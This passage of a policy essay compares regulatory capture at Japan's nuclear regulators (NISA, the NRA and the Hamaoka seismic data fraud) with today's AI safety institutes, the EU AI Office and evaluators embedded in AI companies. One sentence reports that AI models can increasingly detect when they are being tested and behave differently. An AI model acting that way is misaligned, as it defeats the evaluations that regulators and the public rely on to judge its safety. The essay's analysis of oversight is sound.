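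Two people labelled each article independently. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team could have produced quite different counts. The counts also depended heavily on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of those from the forum and 3% of those from Reuters.

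The list is broad, too. A company that exaggerates what its product can do, or breaks a copyright law, has not captured anyone by the definition Wei and colleagues use, unless policy gets worse as a result. Birhane and colleagues say plainly that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms affect regulation. They nevertheless conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. That may be right, but a count of news reports can't establish it. Their study is more useful as a guide to where an investigator might look. (For precedents they turn to tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, and not to nuclear power.)

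Neither study has evidence comparable to that showing NISA asked utilities to write the justification for ignoring station blackouts. Such evidence tends to come out after a disaster, when somebody has the legal power to get it.

### Two fears with one name

People who warn about capture in AI often mean something different from what happened in Japan. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI use the term in Stigler's sense, in which established companies support strict rules, such as licensing, to keep newcomers out. Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (Alpena News, 2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), a paper in *AI & Society* summarised by Longterm Wiki, argues that AI safety rules are especially easy for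 powerful incumbents to exploit.

Fukushima doesn't illustrate this fear. Japan's utilities had regional monopolies, so they had hardly any rivals to shut out, and they wanted fewer binding rules on themselves. Someone who fears weak oversight will want a stronger and more independent regulator, while someone who fears a cartel may want fewer rules or none. Fukushima supports the case for stronger oversight, so citing it as a reason not to license AI companies would be a mistake. Wei and colleagues also suspect that some companies accuse others of capture to serve their own interests.

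A person can reasonably hold both fears. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticises President Trump for thinking AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried much more about weak rules than about companies using policy against competitors. Only three discussed the second problem, and one of them doubted that it applied to an industry with "billion-dollar training runs", which few newcomers could afford anyway. But the former congressional staffer described how one rule could be weak and also hurt competitors. A large company gets its existing practices written into law, so it doesn't have to spend more on safety, while its competitors have to catch up. The first part of this happened in Japan, where NISA accepted as its standard a method for estimating tsunamis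 that the power companies had improperly helped to shape.

### Is AI too different?

Critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology usually object that the two have too little in common. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it can show what not to do. The United States' 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Its failure is a warning against AI agreements that lock in one country's lead, however different the two technologies are.

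This reply is sound but incomplete. For a case to serve as a warning, only its mechanism has to carry over, and officials in any technical field can depend on the companies they oversee. But Hatz also says that differences can be instructive, as when they show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. By the same reasoning, an arrangement that failed in Japanese nuclear power might work in AI if the differences help, so each difference still needs checking.

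Competition is probably the most important difference between the two industries. Japan's utilities didn't compete for the same customers and spoke to the government through one federation. AI companies compete fiercely, which makes a united front harder to maintain, and a regulator could use one company's knowledge to check another's claims. Some experts told Wei and colleagues that AI companies want different and sometimes opposing things. But trade associations generally lobby against regulating general-purpose AI, and one expert called the appearance of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence". Competition also doesn't make any one company more willing to accept an expensive rule, and it gives companies a reason to hurry, which a Japanese utility with a captive market didn't have.

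Another difference is that the hazards at Fukushima were known and other countries had already acted on some of them. The commission could compare NISA's rules with American measures against station blackouts. AI has few settled standards of that kind. Robinson complains that the industry hasn't defined alignment, the aim of making AI respect human values, and that models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them and may behave differently afterwards. Without settled standards, capture in AI is much harder to prove, because a weak rule may reflect honest uncertainty. Capture is no less likely, though, and may be more so, because an official with no outside standard to appeal to has to rely more on what the company says.

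Hatz's reply helps least against the objection that Fukushima is a single case, studied because it ended in disaster. The review repeats earlier writers' warnings that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that one case is a small sample. A regulator whose industry has had no accident doesn't get 900 hours of hearings, so there may be many captured regulators that never preside over a catastrophe, and other plants that NISA regulated on the same coast survived. Adding Deepwater Horizon and the financial crisis doesn't solve the problem, since writers chose those cases for the same reason. Fukushima shows that a regulator with legal powers in a rich democracy can end up serving the industry, but not how often that happens.

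Few regulators have binding authority over AI, so there are few to capture. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, from the American research institute NBR, reports that Japan's AI guidelines are not legally binding and that its AI Promotion Act avoids direct penalties. Japan Today reports that after a White House meeting in 2026, leading AI executives said they had committed to regulating themselves, with internal controls and outside analysts, instead of submitting to government rules. This seriously weakens comparisons between today's AI overseers and NISA, which enforced laws.

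This problem matters less if the comparison is with an earlier stage of the Japanese case. An industry can also use its influence to keep binding rules from being written, and Wei and colleagues count the absence of regulation as a possible result of capture. Japan's regulators left measures against severe accidents to the utilities for nearly two decades, and the utilities were still lobbying to delay binding rules when the tsunami struck.

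## The commission's remedies, in Japan and in AI oversight

### What the commission proposed

The commission made seven recommendations in 2012. Those aimed most directly at capture would have put the regulator under parliamentary oversight and changed how it hired, made decisions and kept records.

In Recommendation 1, NAIIC asked the Diet to set up a permanent committee to supervise the nuclear regulators. NISA had answered mainly to METI, so few people outside the ministry could tell when it gave way to the utilities. The committee would question agencies, academics and interested parties at regular hearings and report on whether its recommendations had been carried out. It would also have its own independent experts, presumably so legislators would not have to rely on the regulator or the industry for technical advice.

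Under Recommendation 5, the new regulator would be independent of the operators, of politics and of any organisation that promoted nuclear power, so that safety officials would no longer serve a minister responsible for energy policy. To end the utilities' private bargaining through FEPC, the commission wanted the regulator to exclude operators from its decisions and publish minutes of its meetings with operators, politicians and ministries that promoted nuclear power. The Diet would take outside advice and then make the final choice of commissioners.

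NISA's lack of expertise had left it dependent on the companies, so the commission asked for staff who met global standards and for exchanges with foreign regulators. It also wanted a no-return rule, "applied without exception", under which officials posted to the regulator could not go back to METI, the ministry that promotes the industry. Officials who expect to return to METI have a good reason not to displease it. The commission also wanted the regulator to be consolidated, because NISA and NSC had never clearly divided their work, and proactive, because NISA had ignored safety measures that other countries adopted.

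These criteria partly conflict, because a regulator that parliament selects and supervises is not fully independent of politics. The commission seems to have trusted open hearings more than it trusted ministries.

### What Japan built

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and NSC in September 2012. The government had published the law creating it, the *Act on the Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority* (2012), on June 27, eight days before the commission delivered its report. So the commission's recommendations can't have shaped the law, although its public hearings may have.

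The act nevertheless meets several of the criteria. It puts the NRA under the Ministry of the Environment instead of METI, and gives its powers to a chairman and four commissioners who exercise them independently. The prime minister appoints them for five years with the consent of both houses of the Diet. Nobody who works for a nuclear operator may serve, and according to Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided*, the government also excluded anyone who had worked for one in the previous three years. The NRA must report to the Diet every year and disclose the information it holds, to guarantee "the public's right to know".

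New safety requirements, including a duty to backfit, followed in July 2013. The backfit duty was probably the most important change, because utilities could no longer gain from delay. Before the accident, TEPCO could keep running its reactors without finishing its backcheck. But all of Japan's reactors had stopped within 14 months of the accident, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). A reactor now has to pass the NRA's review before it can restart, so a utility that delays loses money.

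The Diet did much less. According to Kurokawa and Ninomiya, the House of Representatives had called the commission's members to only one hearing by 2018, and the House of Councillors had taken no substantial action. A special committee of the House of Representatives did gain an advisory board in May 2017, as the commission had recommended, with Kurokawa as chairman.

The government also adopted a much narrower no-return rule than the commission wanted. Sekine reported in *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* that it would apply to only seven senior officials in an agency of 485 people. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry group, some of the NRA's own advisers thought even this rule went too far and made it harder to hire highly qualified staff. This is a real difficulty with the commission's plan, because most people in Japan who knew how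 to regulate a reactor in 2012 had learned at NISA, and many presumably expected to spend their careers in METI.

### "Cosmetic changes"

In 2018, Kurokawa and Ninomiya dismissed the NRA as "cosmetic changes" and thought it had shown too little independence or transparency. Part of their evidence was weak, because it came from "many internationally recognized experts" whom Kurokawa didn't name. They had told him that Japan's safety requirements were still below the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Kurokawa was also judging a government that had neglected his own recommendations.

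The IAEA's review of January 2016 was more moderate. Its leader, the French regulator Philippe Jamet, said that Japan had a comprehensive framework but gave its inspectors too little freedom to react when they found a problem. He thought they should be able to go anywhere in any plant at any time. He was describing a regulator with too little power, which is a different problem from a regulator that serves the industry.

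Better evidence of independence came in November 2024, when the NRA refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because its operator, Japan Atomic Power, could not rule out active faults beneath it. ABC News' *Japanese regulators disqualify a reactor under post-Fukushima safety standards* reports that this was the first rejection under the 2013 standards. The government had adopted a plan in 2022 to maximise the use of nuclear power, so the refusal went against both the company and government policy. It is hard to imagine NISA doing this. But the review took more than eight years, partly because the operator repeatedly covered up data and made mistakes. An NRA panel had already concluded in 2013 that the faults were active.

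That earlier panel was also involved in the NRA's first scandal. In January 2013 Tetsuo Nayuki, a senior official, gave Japan Atomic Power a draft of the panel's report about a week before publication. The Japan Times' *Senior NRA official axed over data leak* (2013) reports that the NRA removed him from his post. Drafts had routinely been shared with the company before, without such consequences.

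The NRA looked much less independent when the government wanted to let old reactors run longer. An Asahi Shimbun editorial republished by RNA News, *Credible nuclear regulation needs independence, transparency* (2023), describes seven closed-door meetings between the NRA's secretariat and METI's energy agency. They began in late July 2022, more than two months before the commissioners told the secretariat to start reviewing the rules. The secretariat kept no records and didn't tell the commissioners. It denied coordinating policy, but during the talks it asked for some safety provisions to be removed from METI's planned bill and began to consider a bill of its own.

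The secretariat argued that its rules on record-keeping did not cover meetings with other ministries. The commission had asked for minutes of such meetings, so the gap between its recommendation and the NRA's practice had visible consequences here. The NRA then ordered the secretariat to record and publish future meetings, but the order did not cover telephone calls, of which there had been dozens. Former METI officials held the top three posts in the secretariat at the time. Even a strict no-return rule would have allowed these appointments, because it only bars officials from going back to METI.

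In February 2023 the commissioners approved the change by four votes to one, JAIF reports. Akira Ishiwatari, who voted against it, had already delayed the decision by objecting at the previous meeting. The public could at least see a commissioner disagree, which had never been possible under NISA.

### Independence or isolation

Some critics have the opposite complaint, that the NRA is too distant from the companies. Suzuki, in *Creating the “shape of this country”*, the conclusion to a ten-year review of the accident's lessons, criticises its "homework" regulation, a term from Tsuyoshi Shiina, who worked in the commission's secretariat. The NRA sets detailed requirements, the utility completes them, and everyone then treats the plant as safe. The utility has little reason to do more than the NRA asks, and both may be unprepared for a danger the NRA overlooked. Suzuki sees this as a new version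 of the "safety myth" from before the accident.

George Apostolakis, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told the review that the NRA had cut itself off to prove its independence, and that its expensive demands were "really killing the industry". Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's first chairman, defended the distance because he feared that private talks would make the public suspicious, and thought that operators "couldn't say anything peculiar" in an open meeting. Suzuki replies that a distrusted company can hardly ask in public for a more efficient rule. He also mentions press reports that NRA members had settled a policy on volcanic ash in private before their public session. If the reports are true, the NRA did not apply its policy of openness to its own discussions.

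Suzuki would rather have the regulator set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents, and let the operator work out how to meet it. He also admires Japan's financial regulator, whose officials discuss future risks with banks instead of only checking minimum standards. Letting operators choose their methods could well produce better safety measures, because a plant's engineers know things about it that no rulebook covers. But this approach resembles the NSC's decision in 1991 to leave measures against severe accidents to the utilities' expertise. Suzuki's version differs in requiring the regulator to confirm that the measures work, so it depends on whether the regulator can check what a company tells it.

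### The Hamaoka data

The NRA failed that test at Hamaoka, a plant in central Japan where scientists expect a very large earthquake. The plant's owner, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking the site might experience, because its engineers would have to design for it. The company told the NRA that it calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chose the wave closest to the average.

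According to CNIC's *Data Fabrication Found in Formulating the Basic Earthquake Ground Motion* (2026), before 2018 the company instead produced several batches of 20 waves, each with its own representative, and picked the representative it liked. From about 2018, its staff first chose a wave that was not the closest to the average, then selected 19 others to make it look like the closest. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that an outside committee found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments and could not judge the other 17 because documents were missing.

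The committee found that the manipulation had begun by 2012. World Nuclear News reports that senior managers dismissed concerns that employees raised inside Chubu in 2019 and 2021. The NRA learned of the problem only in February 2025, from a whistleblower who used a reporting system set up under the reactor law. According to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*, the NRA departed from its usual practice of publishing its dealings with power companies, partly to protect the whistleblower and partly because full transparency would have made the investigation harder.

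Once the NRA knew, it acted firmly. The Star's *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud* (2026) reports that the NRA suspended the review in December 2025, and that in January 2026 it inspected Chubu's headquarters and discussed revoking the plant's permit. In September, Chubu said it would withdraw its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. On December 1, Xinhua cited Japanese media reports that the NRA's secretariat had given the violation the most serious of four grades and that a penalty was likely by the end of the year.

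CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, concludes that the NRA cannot detect false data in an application, and wants utilities to submit their original data for publication. The NRA had no plans in January to look for the same problem at other companies, because its inspections had found no decline in their safety culture. CNIC answers that the inspections hadn't found a decline at Chubu either, which is a good answer whatever one thinks of nuclear power.

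The NRA didn't weaken its rules for Chubu, so Hamaoka was not a case of capture. But the company still knew much more than the regulator, as it had in NISA's day. The new rules may also have given companies a motive to cheat. Utilities had delayed when doing so kept their reactors running, but at Hamaoka delay kept the reactors shut, and staff falsified the data. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that top managers harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the restart because the review was taking so long.

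### Four public bodies for AI

The commission's criteria are fairly easy to apply to the main public bodies that examine advanced AI. Three are AI safety institutes or their successors, which test and study AI systems but have no power to compel companies. Another, the EU AI Office, is a regulator.

| Body | Parent, and whether it promotes AI | Legal power over companies | Access to models | Main publications |
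|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; yes | None | By agreement | Research, testing tools, some test results |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department, through its standards agency; yes | None | By agreement | Technical guidance, some model evaluations |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | An agency under METI; yes | None | By agreement | Guides to evaluation and testing |
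| EU AI Office | European Commission; yes | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can impose fines | By law if necessary | Guidelines and a code of practice |

None of the four meets the commission's first criterion, independence from organisations that promote the industry. Japan's institute comes closest to repeating the old arrangement. The government set it up in 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. METI, the ministry that had housed NISA, oversees the agency, although other ministries help direct the institute's work. METI also subsidises companies that build AI models.

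The resemblance is limited because the Japan AI Safety Institute has no rules to enforce. According to its *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the government is considering whether its guidelines are enough or whether it needs binding rules. The institute's guides explain how to evaluate an AI system and how to attack one to find its weaknesses. Developers can also voluntarily report on how they follow an international code of conduct, and 25 organisations had done so by March 2026.

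The American center has an even more explicit duty to industry. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it, dropping the word "safety", and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. The department also gave it the task of opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center can still test models well while doing that second task, but the commission would not have called it independent.

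The EU AI Office raises the most serious question of capture because companies would gain from influencing how its powers are used. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The AI Office also works on AI innovation and research, so it combines promotion and enforcement much as METI did. However, the Commission answers to 27 governments and an elected parliament that don't all want the same thing from AI.

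For the other three bodies, the bigger problem is that they depend on companies' consent. A company that dislikes an institute's findings can give it less access next time, so the institute has a reason to be tactful. NISA was timid even with a minister's legal powers behind it. It is also hard to tell whether an institute saw everything it needed, because it has no right to look for what a company didn't offer.

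A no-return rule would have to work differently in AI. The commission was worried about officials whose careers lay in METI, whereas an AI tester is more likely to leave for a company. General rules cover some of these moves. The EU can forbid former officials to take certain jobs within two years of leaving, and American law restricts former officials' lobbying on matters they handled. But a strict ban on moving to or from industry would keep the institutes from hiring many of the people who understand the models. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British institute to lead its research.

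The NRA accepts a similar compromise. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) reports that the NRA takes staff on secondment from the companies it regulates and their subcontractors, even in its licensing departments, though they may not handle their own employer's business. CNIC considers these secondments highly unusual for a supposedly independent body, but acknowledges that secondees are a small part of the NRA's staff of 1,064. The ban on handling one's own employer's business would be easy for an AI institute to copy and would place little burden on it.

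### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have also invited private evaluators in. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

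Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its authority. A bank can't refuse examiners, and they can report what they find to a government agency with power over the bank. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has much the same reason to be tactful as a government institute, and perhaps a stronger one if its reputation and funding depend on access.

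The publication terms are better than those at NISA, which kept its evaluations of the tsunami defences secret. An evaluator whose report the company can't veto can warn the public, and METR's presence at both companies lets it compare them. The weak point is redaction. Some secrecy is necessary, because a report could reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model, but if the company decides what is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. It would help if evaluators could state publicly how much the company removed and whether they agreed.

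Hamaoka is the best argument for this kind of closeness. The NRA kept its distance, held its meetings in public and read what Chubu submitted, but for about a decade it missed a manipulation that people inside the company knew about. Someone sitting with the engineers might have noticed that they chose the representative wave first. The commission had wanted something similar in Recommendation 4, which asked that all operators accept monitoring by a Diet-appointed agency with the right to investigate on site. Its monitors would have been as close to an operator as METR's staff are to Anthropic, but the operator would have had no say in who they were, how long they stayed or what they published.
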